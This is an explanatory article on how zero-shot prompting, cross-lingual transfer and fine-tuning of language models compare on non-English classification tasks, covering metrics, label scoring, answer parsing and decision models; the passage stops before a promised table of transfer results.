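# Zero-shot versus fine-tuned evaluation of language models on non-English classification tasks

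## What is compared, and what zero-shot means

Text classification means assigning a text to one class from a fixed list, such as positive, negative or neutral for a tweet, or politics or sport for a news story. Researchers can fine-tune a language model for this by training it further on texts that people have already labelled. Or they can give an existing model the text and a description of the classes, with no labelled examples, which they usually call zero-shot classification. "Zero-shot" has other meanings too, and much of the disagreement about results comes from this ambiguity.

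The choice between zero-shot use and fine-tuning matters most outside English, where labelled texts are scarce and expensive. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2023) collected more than 110,000 tweets in 14 African languages for *AfriSenti*. For most of the languages, three native speakers labelled each tweet, and the team used the majority label and discarded tweets on which all three disagreed. The team struggled to find annotators for Oromo and Tigrinya and ended with about 2,400 to 2,500 tweets in each, too few to set some aside for training. A method that needs no labels would spare people this work if its answers were good enough.

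### Encoders and generative models

Both approaches start from a pre-trained model. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using large amounts of text without human labels. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) describes this process for multilingual BERT (mBERT), which has 179 million weights and a vocabulary of about 120,000 tokens. mBERT learns to predict hidden tokens in Wikipedia text from 104 languages, using the words on both sides. No dictionary or translated sentences link the languages, but they share some tokens, such as "DNA" in English and Chinese text.

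mBERT is an encoder, a transformer (the standard neural network design for text) that reads a whole text at once and represents it as vectors, that is, lists of numbers. XLM-R, an encoder for about 100 languages, and AfriBERTa, an encoder for 11 African ones, also appear often in this literature. An encoder has no built-in way to name a class, so it usually needs fine-tuning first.

A generative model, such as those of the GPT family, predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Users can ask it in words to classify something, because a question is also text that it can continue. A decision model, a newer kind of system, takes a question with a closed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) note that several decision models appeared in September and October 2026.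 They add that the name describes an interface, and that the underlying system may be an ordinary generative model.

Researchers can fine-tune generative models as well as encoders, so comparing an encoder with a generative model is different from comparing a fine-tuned model with a zero-shot one. Many studies change both the type of model and whether it is fine-tuned at once.

### The main classification tasks

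Most of the evidence comes from five tasks, all of which are included in *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 64 African languages. Sentiment classification labels texts as favourable or unfavourable, usually with neutral as a third option. Topic classification sorts texts by subject. Intent classification identifies what a user wants from a digital assistant. The AfroBench dataset for this task has 40 intents, such as freezing a bank account and playing music.

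Hate speech detection is harder to define. The AfroBench data separate "hate", which targets a group, from "abuse", which is merely insulting, and from normal language. One Yorùbá tweet calls the members of an ethnic group brainless. Human annotators labelled it "hate", but Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled it "abuse" when the prompt contained only the definitions, and "hate" when the prompt also contained five labelled examples.

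Natural language inference classifies a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment (the premise makes the hypothesis true), contradiction or neutral. Few people need this as a product, but it is important as training material for other tasks.

Scores on different tasks are not directly comparable, since guessing gets about a third of the answers right with three equally common classes and one in 40 with 40. Llama 2 7B, an older open model, scored 33.8 on inference in AfroBench, which is about what guessing would achieve.

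### Fine-tuning step by step

Take an encoder and a sentiment task with three classes. The encoder turns each token into a vector, which in mBERT has 768 numbers. Software also places a special marker before the text, and the vector at that marker, h, serves as a summary of the whole. Nothing in pre-training connects h with the classes positive, negative and neutral. The researcher therefore adds a new output layer, a grid of weights W with one row per class, here 3 × 768 = 2,304 numbers that start out random. Multiplying W by h gives a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

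p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3)]

Training compares these probabilities with the human label. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.51 when that probability is 0.6 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. An algorithm then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This normally changes the encoder as well as the new layer. The procedure repeats for each batch of texts. Wu and Dredze used batches of 16 or 32 texts and made three or four passes through the training data.

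When one class is much more common than the others, a model can lower its average loss by favouring that class. To counteract this, Piccolo and colleagues multiply each text's loss by a weight that depends on its class. With four classes, the weight is N/(4n), where N is the number of training texts and n is the number in that class. A class with 25 per cent of the texts gets a weight of 1, and a class with 2.5 per cent gets a weight of 10.

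After too many passes, the model begins to fit chance patterns in the training texts. To guard against this, researchers use a validation set, which consists of labelled texts that are not used to update the weights. Piccolo and colleagues measured performance on their validation set after every pass, stopped after five passes without improvement, and ran only the best version on the test texts. In cross-language experiments, the language of the validation set also matters. Wu and Dredze chose all their settings on English validation data, because choosing them on labelled German or Chinese texts would have used labels that the experiment assumes are unavailable.

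Fine-tuning results still depend partly on chance, because the new layer's starting values and the order of the training texts are random. A number called the random seed fixes both, and careful studies repeat the training with several seeds. In Piccolo and colleagues' experiments, the best and worst of three seeds differed by about two points on average within a single dataset, so a one-point lead from a single run is weak evidence of a real difference.

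The new output layer has one row per class, so it cannot return a class that was absent from training. *Label Agnostic Pre-training for Zero-shot Text Classification* (2023) gives this as the reason standard fine-tuning fails when new labels are introduced. The class names also have no effect on training, which would run identically if positive, negative and neutral were called 0, 1 and 2.

### Five training conditions

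AfriSenti contains the Igbo tweet *akowaro ya ofuma nne kai daalu nwanne mmadu*, roughly praise for a good explanation followed by thanks. Its human label is positive. Suppose the tweet is in the test data and a researcher wants a model to classify it. The researcher could use any of the following labelled data.

| Labelled data used | Name | What happens to the Igbo tweet |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zero-shot prompting | A generative model receives the tweet and a question that names the three classes |
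| Labels for a different task, such as inference | Transfer from another task | A model fine-tuned on inference pairs rates whether the tweet entails "this text is positive", then does the same for the other classes |
| Labels for the same task in another language | Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer | An encoder fine-tuned on labelled English tweets classifies the Igbo tweet |
| Labels for the same task from another dataset | Out-of-domain fine-tuning | An encoder fine-tuned on labelled Igbo film reviews classifies the tweet |
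| The target dataset's own training split | In-domain fine-tuning | An encoder fine-tuned on AfriSenti's 10,193 Igbo training tweets classifies the tweet |

Authors have used "zero-shot" for every row except the last.

Zero-shot prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. Ojo and colleagues wrote their prompts in English and left the tweets in their original language. In one version, they ask whether the statement's sentiment is neutral, positive or negative and request only the label. Software can read the class from the model's output in more than one way. The "none" in the table refers only to what the researcher supplies. Companies rarely disclose what their models trained on, so Piccolo and colleagues call their systems zero-shot with respect to the task and datasets, "not in an absolute sense". Choosing a prompt can also involve labels. Ojo and colleagues tried five wordings per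 classification task and reported the best, which can be identified only with labelled texts.

Transfer from another task goes back to *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, in which Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) trained BERT on English inference data and then used it to detect topics, emotions and emergency needs. They turned each class into a sentence, such as "this text is about sports", and had the model judge whether the text entailed it. They also distinguished a restrictive definition of zero-shot, in which the model trains on labelled texts for some of the classes and the test includes additional ones, from a "wild" definition, in which it never trains on labelled texts for any of the classes.

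Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer does not count as zero-shot under the wild definition, because the English training tweets carry the same labels that the Igbo test requires. The "zero" here refers to the number of labelled examples in the target language. Wu and Dredze use the term in this sense for training and selecting a model in a source language, then applying it directly to another. *NaijaSenti* (2022) does this with English tweets and four Nigerian languages, and Muhammad and colleagues do the same for Oromo and Tigrinya, which had no training data of their own.

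The usage extends to generative models. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2026) fine-tunes three of them and an mBERT system to label sentences in scientific abstracts as background, method, result and so on, and describes the whole set-up as zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. A generative model's "zero-shot" score may therefore come after fine-tuning on several thousand labelled abstracts in French.

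Out-of-domain fine-tuning keeps the task but uses texts from a different source, and the classes may differ too. The Igbo film reviews in the table, from *NollySenti* (Shode, Adelani and colleagues, 2023), are all labelled either positive or negative. An encoder fine-tuned on them might classify the thank-you tweet correctly, but it could never label a tweet neutral.

Shode and colleagues' own experiments run in the opposite direction, from tweets to reviews, and show how much the condition matters when the encoder and the test set stay the same. They fine-tuned AfriBERTa on different labelled data and tested it on 500 film reviews in each language:

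| Training data | Accuracy on Igbo reviews | Accuracy on Yorùbá reviews |
|---|---|---|
| English reviews of Nigerian films | 78.9 | 72.8 |
| Tweets in the test language | 78.4 | 66.0 |
| Film reviews in the test language | 88.4 | 90.9 |

The paper calls both upper rows zero-shot. A classifier trained on only 410 Igbo reviews scored ten points higher than one trained on the tweets, which numbered 12,000 to 19,000 per language. When the team trained on 25,000 English reviews from the film site IMDB, changing both the language and the dataset, accuracy on Igbo fell to 71.2.

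A claim that a zero-shot system matches or beats fine-tuning means little unless the reader knows what data the fine-tuned model was trained on. In Piccolo and colleagues' study of emotions in five languages, the decision model Jev averaged 0.708 on a scale from 0 to 1. One encoder, tabularisai, averaged 0.717 after in-domain fine-tuning, slightly above Jev, but only 0.553 after fine-tuning on other datasets.

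### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly. It works well when the classes are about equally common, as in Shode and colleagues' test sets, where half the reviews are positive, but it can be badly misleading when the classes are unbalanced.

F1 measures success on a single class and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the texts assigned to the class that really belong to it. Recall is the share of the texts in the class that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

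F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the texts correctly assigned to the class, FP those wrongly assigned to it, and FN those that belong to it but went elsewhere. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Suppose a test set has 100 texts: 80 neutral, 12 positive and 8 negative. Classifier A labels every text neutral, so its accuracy is 0.80. For the neutral class, it has 80 correct assignments, 20 wrong ones and no misses, so its F1 is 160/180, or 0.89. It finds no positive or negative texts, so its F1 is 0 for both of those classes, and its macro-F1 is 0.89/3, or about 0.30.

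Classifier B predicts all three classes. It correctly labels 60 of the neutral texts, 9 of the positive and 6 of the negative. It labels 10 of the other 20 neutral texts positive and 10 negative, and it labels the remaining 5 positive and negative texts neutral.

| | Classifier A (always neutral) | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, neutral | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| F1, positive | 0 | 0.58 |
| F1, negative | 0 | 0.50 |
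| Macro-F1 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Accuracy puts A ahead, although A is useless to anyone who wants to find complaints. Macro-F1 puts B ahead by a wide margin.

When a class is very rare, a single text can change macro-F1 substantially. One of Piccolo and colleagues' test sets of Facebook posts contains only one text labelled fear. With four classes, that text can move macro-F1 by as much as 0.25. Some researchers, including Yin and colleagues, instead weight each class's F1 by its frequency, which restores much of the bias towards common classes. The measure a paper reports is worth checking, but it is not always clear. Muhammad and colleagues caption one table of results as accuracy and then discuss the differences in it as F1 points.

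### Higher scores and evidence of transfer

Comparisons of zero-shot and fine-tuned models tend to mix the practical question of which method scores higher on a particular task in a particular language with the question of whether the model transfers knowledge from one language or task to another. A good answer to the first question can leave the second unanswered.

An encoder fine-tuned on 10,193 Igbo tweets may outperform a prompted model because of those tweets alone, with no help from other languages. A prompted model may do well because its pre-training data included the test set or a lot of similar text. Ojo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether high scores in their benchmark reflect generalisation or exposure to similar content. The reason for a high score may not matter much to someone who has to sort Igbo customer messages next week, but it is central to any claim about how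 the model would perform in a language with no such text online.

Showing transfer requires a different measure, such as the transfer gap, which is the score in the fine-tuning language minus the score in the target language. Yamauchi and Katsurai report averages that allow a rough estimate of it. The generative model Qwen2.5-3B reached a macro-F1 of 0.611 when the training and test languages were the same and 0.525 when they differed, while the system built on mBERT reached 0.488 and 0.394. Qwen scored 12 to 13 points higher in both settings, which could easily be mistaken for much better transfer, but the two systems lost almost the same amount when the language changed, 8.6 points for Qwen and 9.4 for the mBERT system. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Qwen received one sentence at a time and the mBERT system also used the surrounding sentences.

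A small gap can also mislead, because a model may do badly in both languages. *NaijaSenti* addresses this by finding how many labelled tweets in a Nigerian language a classifier would need to do as well as one trained on English tweets, and how many it would need to beat one that always returns the most common class.

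## How a model gives a class without training on the task

If a researcher adds an output layer for three sentiment classes to BERT and tests the model without further training, accuracy will be near chance. This would happen even if BERT's vectors separated the three classes perfectly, so the score provides no information about BERT.

The cause is the new layer's random starting weights. Software draws every class's row of weights from the same distribution, so for any text, each of the K classes has a 1/K chance of getting the highest score. Averaged over many random seeds, accuracy is therefore 1/K, whatever the summary vector h contains. Accuracy with a single seed can be far from that average. BERT tends to produce similar summary vectors for different texts, so an untrained layer often gives nearly every text the same class, and its accuracy is then about that class's share of the test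 set.

A public encoder that has already been fine-tuned can give a class without further training because its output layer is no longer random. Piccolo and colleagues ran two public emotion encoders this way. One, tabularisai, returns 11 emotions, so the team ignored the seven outside their task and rescaled the probabilities of the other four. This approach works only if a published model's classes include the ones the researcher wants. Otherwise, the researcher has to recast the task as something a model can already do, such as filling a gap in a sentence or continuing a text.

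### Filling a gap with a class word

BERT is pre-trained to predict hidden tokens, so it can rate how well a word fits a gap without further training. In *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, Schick and Schütze (2020) used this ability to build a classification method called Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET). The researcher supplies a pattern, which turns the text into a sentence with one gap, and a verbalizer, which assigns each class a word from the model's vocabulary.

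Richter-Pechanski, Wiesenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical information extraction for Low-resource languages with Few-shot learning*, applied the method to German doctors' letters, where the task was to say which section of the letter a paragraph came from. One of their patterns adds the word "Sektion" and a gap, so that "Keine peripheren Ödeme" (no peripheral oedema) becomes "Keine peripheren Ödeme Sektion ___". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. Software then looks up the tokens that stand for classes, ignores all the others and rescales. *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020) gives the formula, in which P(x) is the text with its gap and v(y) is the word for class y:

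p(y | x) = p_M(v(y) | P(x)) / Σ_y′ p_M(v(y′) | P(x))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. Suppose the word for "findings" has a probability of 0.004, the word for "medication" has 0.001, and the other class words have practically none. The formula then gives 0.8 for findings and 0.2 for medication. This looks fairly confident, although the model has put 99.5 per cent of its probability on words that do not name any class.

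Up to this point the method uses no labels. The full PET procedure then fine-tunes one copy of the model per pattern on a few labelled texts, uses the copies together to label a large unlabelled collection, and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. Published "PET" scores therefore usually come from a lightly trained system.

The class words are awkward to find because each has to be a single token. The obvious word for the section on a patient's history is "Anamnese", but it is not in the vocabulary of gbert, a German BERT model. Schick, Schmid and Schütze (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification*, proposed a way to find suitable words automatically. The method needs labelled examples, so Richter-Pechanski and colleagues used it in all their tests except the zero-shot ones.

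The models did badly in those tests. With nine classes, uniform guessing would get 11.1 per cent right. Always answering "Befunde" (findings), the section that accounts for 3,914 of the 9,675 test paragraphs, would get 40.5 per cent. The base version of gbert scored 7.2 per cent, and extra pre-training on cardiology letters raised this to 15 per cent at best. Only medbertde, a BERT model pre-trained on German medical texts, scored above 16 per cent, reaching 28.3 per cent. After standard fine-tuning on all 39,583 training paragraphs, which came from the same hospital department as the test letters, both gbert and medbertde scored above 96 per cent.

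The public gbert model probably had much of the relevant knowledge about doctors' letters before it saw those 39,583 paragraphs, but the hand-picked class words failed to bring it out. With only 20 labelled paragraphs per class, 180 in all, PET took the same model to about 68 per cent. So few examples could hardly have taught it German medical vocabulary, though PET also had the unlabelled letters to help it. The 7.2 per cent is also exactly what a classifier would score by putting every paragraph in "Abschluss", the closing remarks. That may be a coincidence, but a model can score below chance by favouring a single class word.

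Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer, which is a handicap when labels are this scarce. With the best gbert variant and 20 paragraphs per class, PET reached 79.1 per cent, while standard fine-tuning reached 48.6 per cent. The wording of the pattern mattered much less at that stage, since patterns containing only the paragraph and a gap still reached 78.2 per cent.

### Testing a sentence about the text

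The inference method uses an encoder fine-tuned on natural language inference, so its output layer is already trained to rate whether one sentence follows from another. Software pairs the text with one sentence per class, such as "This text is about sports", and picks the class whose sentence is rated most likely to follow from the text. Classes don't need single-token names, and adding a class requires only a new sentence. The model must run once per class, so a dataset with 40 intents takes 40 runs per text.

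Yin and colleagues trained three copies of BERT, each on a different English dataset. Two datasets contained inference pairs, and the third paired factual claims with evidence. They reduced the labels to "entailment" and "non-entailment", then combined the three models' probabilities. On Yahoo questions spread evenly across ten topics, the combination reached 45.7 per cent accuracy, against 10.0 for always giving the same answer. On emotion classification, its frequency-weighted F1 was 25.2, against 5.9 for always giving the most common class.

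So the model was using the texts, but its accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the sentence it had to test. The team tried replacing each class name with its dictionary definition, so that "sports" became "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition". Accuracy on topics then dropped from 44.9 to 14.5 per cent for the copy trained on RTE, one of the inference datasets. Among the types of emergency, the combined model did well on concrete classes such as water and shelter and poorly on abstract ones such as regime change.

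The work above was all in English. For another language, the encoder must also transfer its inference skill to that language, and an English-only model is a poor choice for that. *Language Models are Few-shot Multilingual Learners* (Winata, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) compared BART, an English model fine-tuned on English inference pairs, with XLM-R fine-tuned on XNLI, a multilingual inference dataset. The task was to classify the intent of requests such as "zeige mir meine wecker" (show me my alarms).

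| Accuracy on intents | English | German | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 15.3 | 15.1 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| BART, English inference data | 43.4 | 24.8 | 36.1 | 24.8 |
| XLM-R, multilingual inference data | 53.4 | 54.3 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Best system with full training data | 94.0 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 89.6 |

XLM-R is larger than BART and also scored higher in English, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of multilingual training. But its lead grew from 10 points in English to almost 30 in German. XLM-R's scores hardly changed across languages and remained 35 to 40 points below those from full training.

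### Scoring the class names

A generative model gives a probability to every possible next token. Software can use this to measure how probable each class name is as a continuation of the prompt, without the model producing any text. It attaches the first class name to the prompt, reads off the probability of each token in the name, and repeats this for the other classes. For a label y that consists of ℓ tokens, y_1 to y_ℓ, after a prompt x, the summed score is

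S(y) = log P(y_1 | x) + log P(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log P(y_ℓ | x, y_1, …, y_ℓ₋₁)

and the per-token score is S(y)/ℓ. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so S(y) is the log-probability of the whole label. It is never positive, and a value closer to zero means a more probable label.

Summing a label's token log-probabilities can give a different class from averaging them. In an invented example, label A is one token with a log-probability of −2.0, and label B is three tokens with log-probabilities of −0.9, −0.6 and −0.7. The sums are −2.0 for A and −2.2 for B, so the summed score gives A. The averages are −2.0 for A and −0.73 for B, so the per-token score gives B.

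A third option is to adjust for how probable each label is without the text. The researcher runs the prompt again with an empty input in place of the text and subtracts each label's resulting score from its original one. If A gets −1.0 on the empty input and B gets −2.5, the subtraction raises B's score by 1.5 more than A's.

| | Label A | Label B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed score | −2.0 | −2.2 | A |
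| Per-token score | −2.0 | −0.73 | B |
| Summed score with an empty input | −1.0 | −2.5 | |
| Summed score minus empty-input score | −1.0 | +0.3 | B |

The text made label B about 1.35 times as probable as before (e to the power 0.3) and cut the probability of label A to 0.37 of its earlier value. A had the higher plain sum only because it is a common word that the model gives a high probability after almost any prompt.

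*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explains why the most probable label can be the wrong one. A model spreads its probability over every string that could come next, including synonyms of the labels that are not on the list. If the question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water and the right option is "whirlpool bath", much of the probability goes to "bathtub", and a less sensible option may score higher. The paper's remedy is the subtraction in the table, but it replaces the empty input with the end of the prompt, such as "the answer is:", which at least makes an answer of the right kind likely.

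Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar correction in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's generative model of 2020, a balanced set of texts on 14 topics and found that it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, GPT-3 tended to choose a label more often if its name was more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67). Their correction divides each label's probability by its average probability when the text is replaced with "N/A", an empty string and a mask symbol. They call this contextual calibration, though in statistics "calibration" usually means that answers given with, for example, 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time.

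The corrections can change a score substantially. Holtzman and colleagues tested a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights on English film reviews, half positive and half negative. The same model classified 54.5 per cent of the same reviews correctly with the plain probabilities and 80.0 per cent after their correction. Someone who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model could barely tell praise from criticism. The largest GPT-3 scored 63.6 per cent with the plain probabilities, 71.4 per cent with their correction and 75.8 per cent with contextual calibration.

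No scoring rule is best on every task. On HellaSwag, where the options are long continuations of a passage, the largest GPT-3 scored 57.6 with the sum, 77.2 with the per-token average and 53.5 with the subtraction. Empty inputs cause another problem when the task involves a pair of sentences. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that if both sentences are "N/A", the model may treat the second as following from the first, because they are identical. The supposedly neutral input then favours "entailment", and the correction introduces a new bias.

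Label length causes little trouble when the labels are common English words, which often take one token each. It is a bigger problem in languages that the model's vocabulary covers poorly. Developers derive the vocabulary from training text, so frequent English words get their own tokens, while words in a rarer language may split into three or more. Each extra token adds another negative number to the label's summed score. If the word for "positive" is one token and the word for "negative" is four, the summed scores may favour "positive" even before the model is given a text to classify.

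Averaging can overcorrect in favor of long labels, because the later pieces of a word are often almost certain once the first is in place. In another invented case, a four-piece label has log-probabilities of −3.2, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. Its average is −0.88, which beats a one-token label at −1.5, even though the long label is about seven times less probable. Subtracting the empty-input score handles this better, since the log-probabilities of the extra pieces appear in both terms and largely cancel.

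The same problem affects comparisons between languages. If a model does worse in Yorùbá than in English when the labels are in the language of the text, part of the difference may come from how the labels split into tokens. Using English labels for every language keeps the number of label tokens constant, though some models do better with instructions in the language of the text.

### Early results outside English

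Two studies from 2021 and 2022 show how these methods worked with the first generative models that researchers could run themselves. The studies are useful as history, but their scores are not a guide to current models.

Winata and colleagues tested GPT-style models trained mainly on English, and T5, a related design. To avoid the label-length problem, they gave the model a separate prompt for each intent, in effect asking whether that intent was right. They then used the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next token to compute P(true)/[P(true) + P(false)], and chose the intent with the highest value. Every intent was therefore scored on the same two words. An earlier method had the model write "true" or "false" itself, but the model sometimes wrote something else.

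The largest model, with 6 billion weights, classified 81.0 per cent of German requests correctly, 84.2 per cent of Spanish and 85.0 per cent of French. Systems fine-tuned on the full training data had reached about 90 per cent. Each prompt contained labelled examples, up to 40 for models with room for them, so this was not zero-shot prompting. More surprisingly, accuracy on German requests was still 79.4 per cent when the examples were in English.

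In *mGPT*, Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues (2022) trained two generative models, with 1.3 and 13 billion weights, on text in 61 languages and tested them with no examples. For natural language inference, they joined the two sentences with "right?" and one of the words "Yes", "Also" or "No", which stood for entailment, neutral and contradiction. They added up the log-probabilities of each resulting text and chose the class with the highest total. They classified hate speech similarly, placing "The sentence is normal" or "The sentence is hateful" before the text, so the total also reflected how probable the text was after the label.

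On inference, the smaller model averaged 40.6 per cent across languages and the larger one 42.6, where guessing would give 33.3. On hate speech, they averaged 50.0 and 53.1, where guessing between the two classes would give 50.0. Both models scored exactly 50.0 in Polish, as did two models from a rival family, XGLM. A model would get this score if it gave every text the same class and the test set was balanced.

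Four years later, results for inference were very different. In *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?*, Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured a macro-F1 of 81.0 for the decision model Jev on ViNLI, a Vietnamese inference dataset. The tests differ, but the choice of dataset alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

### Letting the model write its answer

Most people who classify texts with a generative model ask it for the name of the class and read the answer. Piccolo and colleagues limited answers to 16 tokens for Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, and 64 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. A short program called a parser turns the answer into a class.

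This method works without the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. GPT-6 Luna's interface returns only the probability of the chosen answer, so outside researchers cannot use label scoring on it. Where both methods are possible, the choice may make little difference, since Qwen3.5-2B did about equally well with either.

The parser needs a rule for what counts as an answer. Piccolo and colleagues accepted an output only if it named exactly one of the four emotions. Under this rule, "The emotion is joy" is valid, but "joy, not anger" is invalid because it names two. A parser that looks only for English names would also reject "alegría" (Spanish for "joy"), even when joy is the right answer. A looser parser recovers some of these answers but can misread others, for example by finding "hateful" in "not hateful".

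The way evaluators handle invalid answers affects the score. Suppose a model is asked to classify 100 tweets as positive, neutral or negative. It gives 90 valid answers, of which 72 are correct, and 10 invalid ones. Of the 10 tweets with invalid answers, 6 are neutral.

| Treatment of the 10 invalid answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 72/100 = 0.72 |
| Leave them out | 72/90 = 0.80 |
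| Replace each with a random class | about 0.75 |
| Replace each with "neutral" | 78/100 = 0.78 |

Leaving out invalid answers raises the score most for the models that are worst at following instructions. It also means that models are scored on different sets of texts, which may differ in difficulty if one model tends to give invalid answers to ambiguous tweets. Counting invalid answers as errors measures how the whole system would perform in use, but it mixes formatting errors with failures to recognise the sentiment. Replacing invalid answers with "neutral" raises the score most on datasets where neutral texts are common. If a paper reports the number of invalid answers, readers can see how much this choice could affect the score.

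When macro-F1 is the metric, an invalid answer counted as an error lowers recall for the true class but does not affect precision, because it does not assign the text to a wrong class. Suppose a model labels 20 of 30 positive tweets correctly and 5 wrongly, gives invalid answers for the other 5, and also labels 5 non-positive tweets as positive. F1 for the positive class is 40/(40 + 5 + 10), or 0.73. If the tweets with invalid answers were excluded, it would be 40/(40 + 5 + 5), or 0.80.

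If the scoring software stores invalid answers under a name such as "unknown", it may treat "unknown" as an extra class with an F1 of zero. In a three-class task, this would lower a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.54. Ha and colleagues calculated macro-F1 only over classes that occur in the human labels, which prevents this error.

With current models, invalid answers are often too rare to matter. Piccolo and colleagues counted them as errors in their main experiment, where GPT-6 Luna gave 9 in 50,532 requests and Qwen3.5-2B gave 6. But the number depends on the prompt. When the team changed the instructions from Italian to English, Qwen3.5-2B's count rose to 178, still only 0.35 per cent of requests.

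Constrained decoding prevents most invalid answers by blocking, at each step, every token that could not continue one of the class names. However, the researcher can no longer see when the model would have written something outside the list, because those texts now receive a class too.

### Decision models

A decision model receives the question, the options and the text as separate fields, usually with a short description of each option. The predicted class is the option with the highest probability, so the output needs no parser, but a request can still fail. When Piccolo and colleagues tested OpenAI Decisions, it returned 4 empty answers in the main experiment, which they counted as errors.

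How a system chooses a class is often unknown. TypeSafe AI does not disclose how Jev works. OpenAI Decisions ran on GPT-6 Luna in these tests, but OpenAI does not document how the endpoint obtains its probabilities. They may come from label scoring.

Strands Decider 2B is more open. Its developers started from Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a generative model with 2 billion weights that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They added an adapter (a small set of extra trainable weights) and a read-out head, a small layer that turns the model's internal representation into one probability per option. They trained it partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, in this case Qwen3.5-4B.

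The read-out head resembles the output layer of a fine-tuned encoder, except that each request includes the options, so the same trained head can be used with different lists of classes. The head's training data are undocumented and may have included emotion datasets.

A decision model such as Strands Decider is faster than a generative model because it produces all its probabilities after processing the request once, while a generative model needs a further step for every token of its answer. When Piccolo and colleagues sent requests one at a time, GPT-6 Luna took 5.4 times as long as OpenAI Decisions. The probabilities are informative but somewhat unreliable. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 9 percentage points for the three decision models, compared with 13 for encoders fine-tuned on the target dataset.

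Ha and colleagues tested three much smaller decision models on their own machines: LAYA, GLiNER2.5-multi-Decide and Quyet. Each has around 300 million weights. Quyet accepts at most ten options, so they had to leave it out of a test with 28 intents.

A closed list of options guarantees that an answer is valid, but not that it is correct. With English label descriptions, GLiNER2.5 assigned "other" to 692 of 693 Vietnamese texts in an emotion dataset and "hate" to 6,678 of 6,680 in a hate speech dataset. Its macro-F1 scores were 5.1 and 6.3 out of 100. Every answer was valid, so a check for invalid output would have missed the problem, but a count of how often the model chose each class would have revealed it.

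## Fine-tuning in one language and testing in another

A news agency with labelled stories in English but none in Japanese could use zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. Researchers test this method with a fairly fixed procedure. They fine-tune a multilingual encoder on English training texts and save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) at regular intervals. They score each checkpoint on English validation texts, then run the best one unchanged on test texts in every language. One training run in English therefore gives a score for each language that has a test set.

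The most common test of this kind is *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), a set of inference pairs in 15 languages. The team took 2,500 English sentences from ten kinds of source, such as government documents and phone calls, and workers wrote three hypotheses for each, one per inference class. Professional translators put the resulting 7,500 pairs into the other 14 languages, including Swahili and Urdu, and the team copied the English labels. Two bilingual annotators then relabelled samples of the pairs to check them. They agreed with the original label 85 per cent of the time in English and 83 per cent in French, so translation probably changed few labels, at least in French.

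XNLI has no human-written training pairs outside English. Researchers usually train models on about 393,000 English pairs from an older dataset, MultiNLI, so they largely have to measure transfer when they use the benchmark.

*XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) turned the procedure into a common set of rules for nine tasks and 40 languages. Developers could pre-train on any unlabelled text, but had to fine-tune only on English and choose their settings using English validation data. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that English is not generally the best source language, but chose it because many tasks had training data only in English and because using a single source language means training each model only once per task. Only two of the nine tasks, XNLI and PAWS-X, involve classifying texts. PAWS-X tests whether models can tell if two sentences are paraphrases, and covers seven languages.

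### The transfer gap and the transfer loss

Write A(S, T) for the accuracy of a model fine-tuned in source language S and tested in target language T. Researchers can then compare the transfer gap with a second measure, the transfer loss:

transfer gap = A(S, S) − A(S, T)

transfer loss = A(T, T) − A(S, T)

The gap compares one model's scores on two test sets. The loss (unrelated to the cross-entropy loss that training reduces) compares two models on one test set, and measures how much lower the score is without training data in the target language. Subtracting the loss from the gap leaves A(S, S) − A(T, T), the difference between the scores in the two languages when each has its own training data. The gap and the loss are equal only if the task is equally hard for the encoder in both languages.

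XTREME reports gaps for its classification tasks but not losses, because those tasks lack human-written training data in the target languages. Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus*, provide what is missing. Their dataset has 200,000 training reviews and 5,000 test reviews in each of six languages, all written by customers in that language. The task is to predict the star rating from one to five, and each rating is equally common, so guessing would get 20 per cent right. They fine-tuned mBERT in every language and tested it in every other. In English, it reached 63.3 per cent after fine-tuning on English reviews. The gap and loss below follow from their published accuracies:

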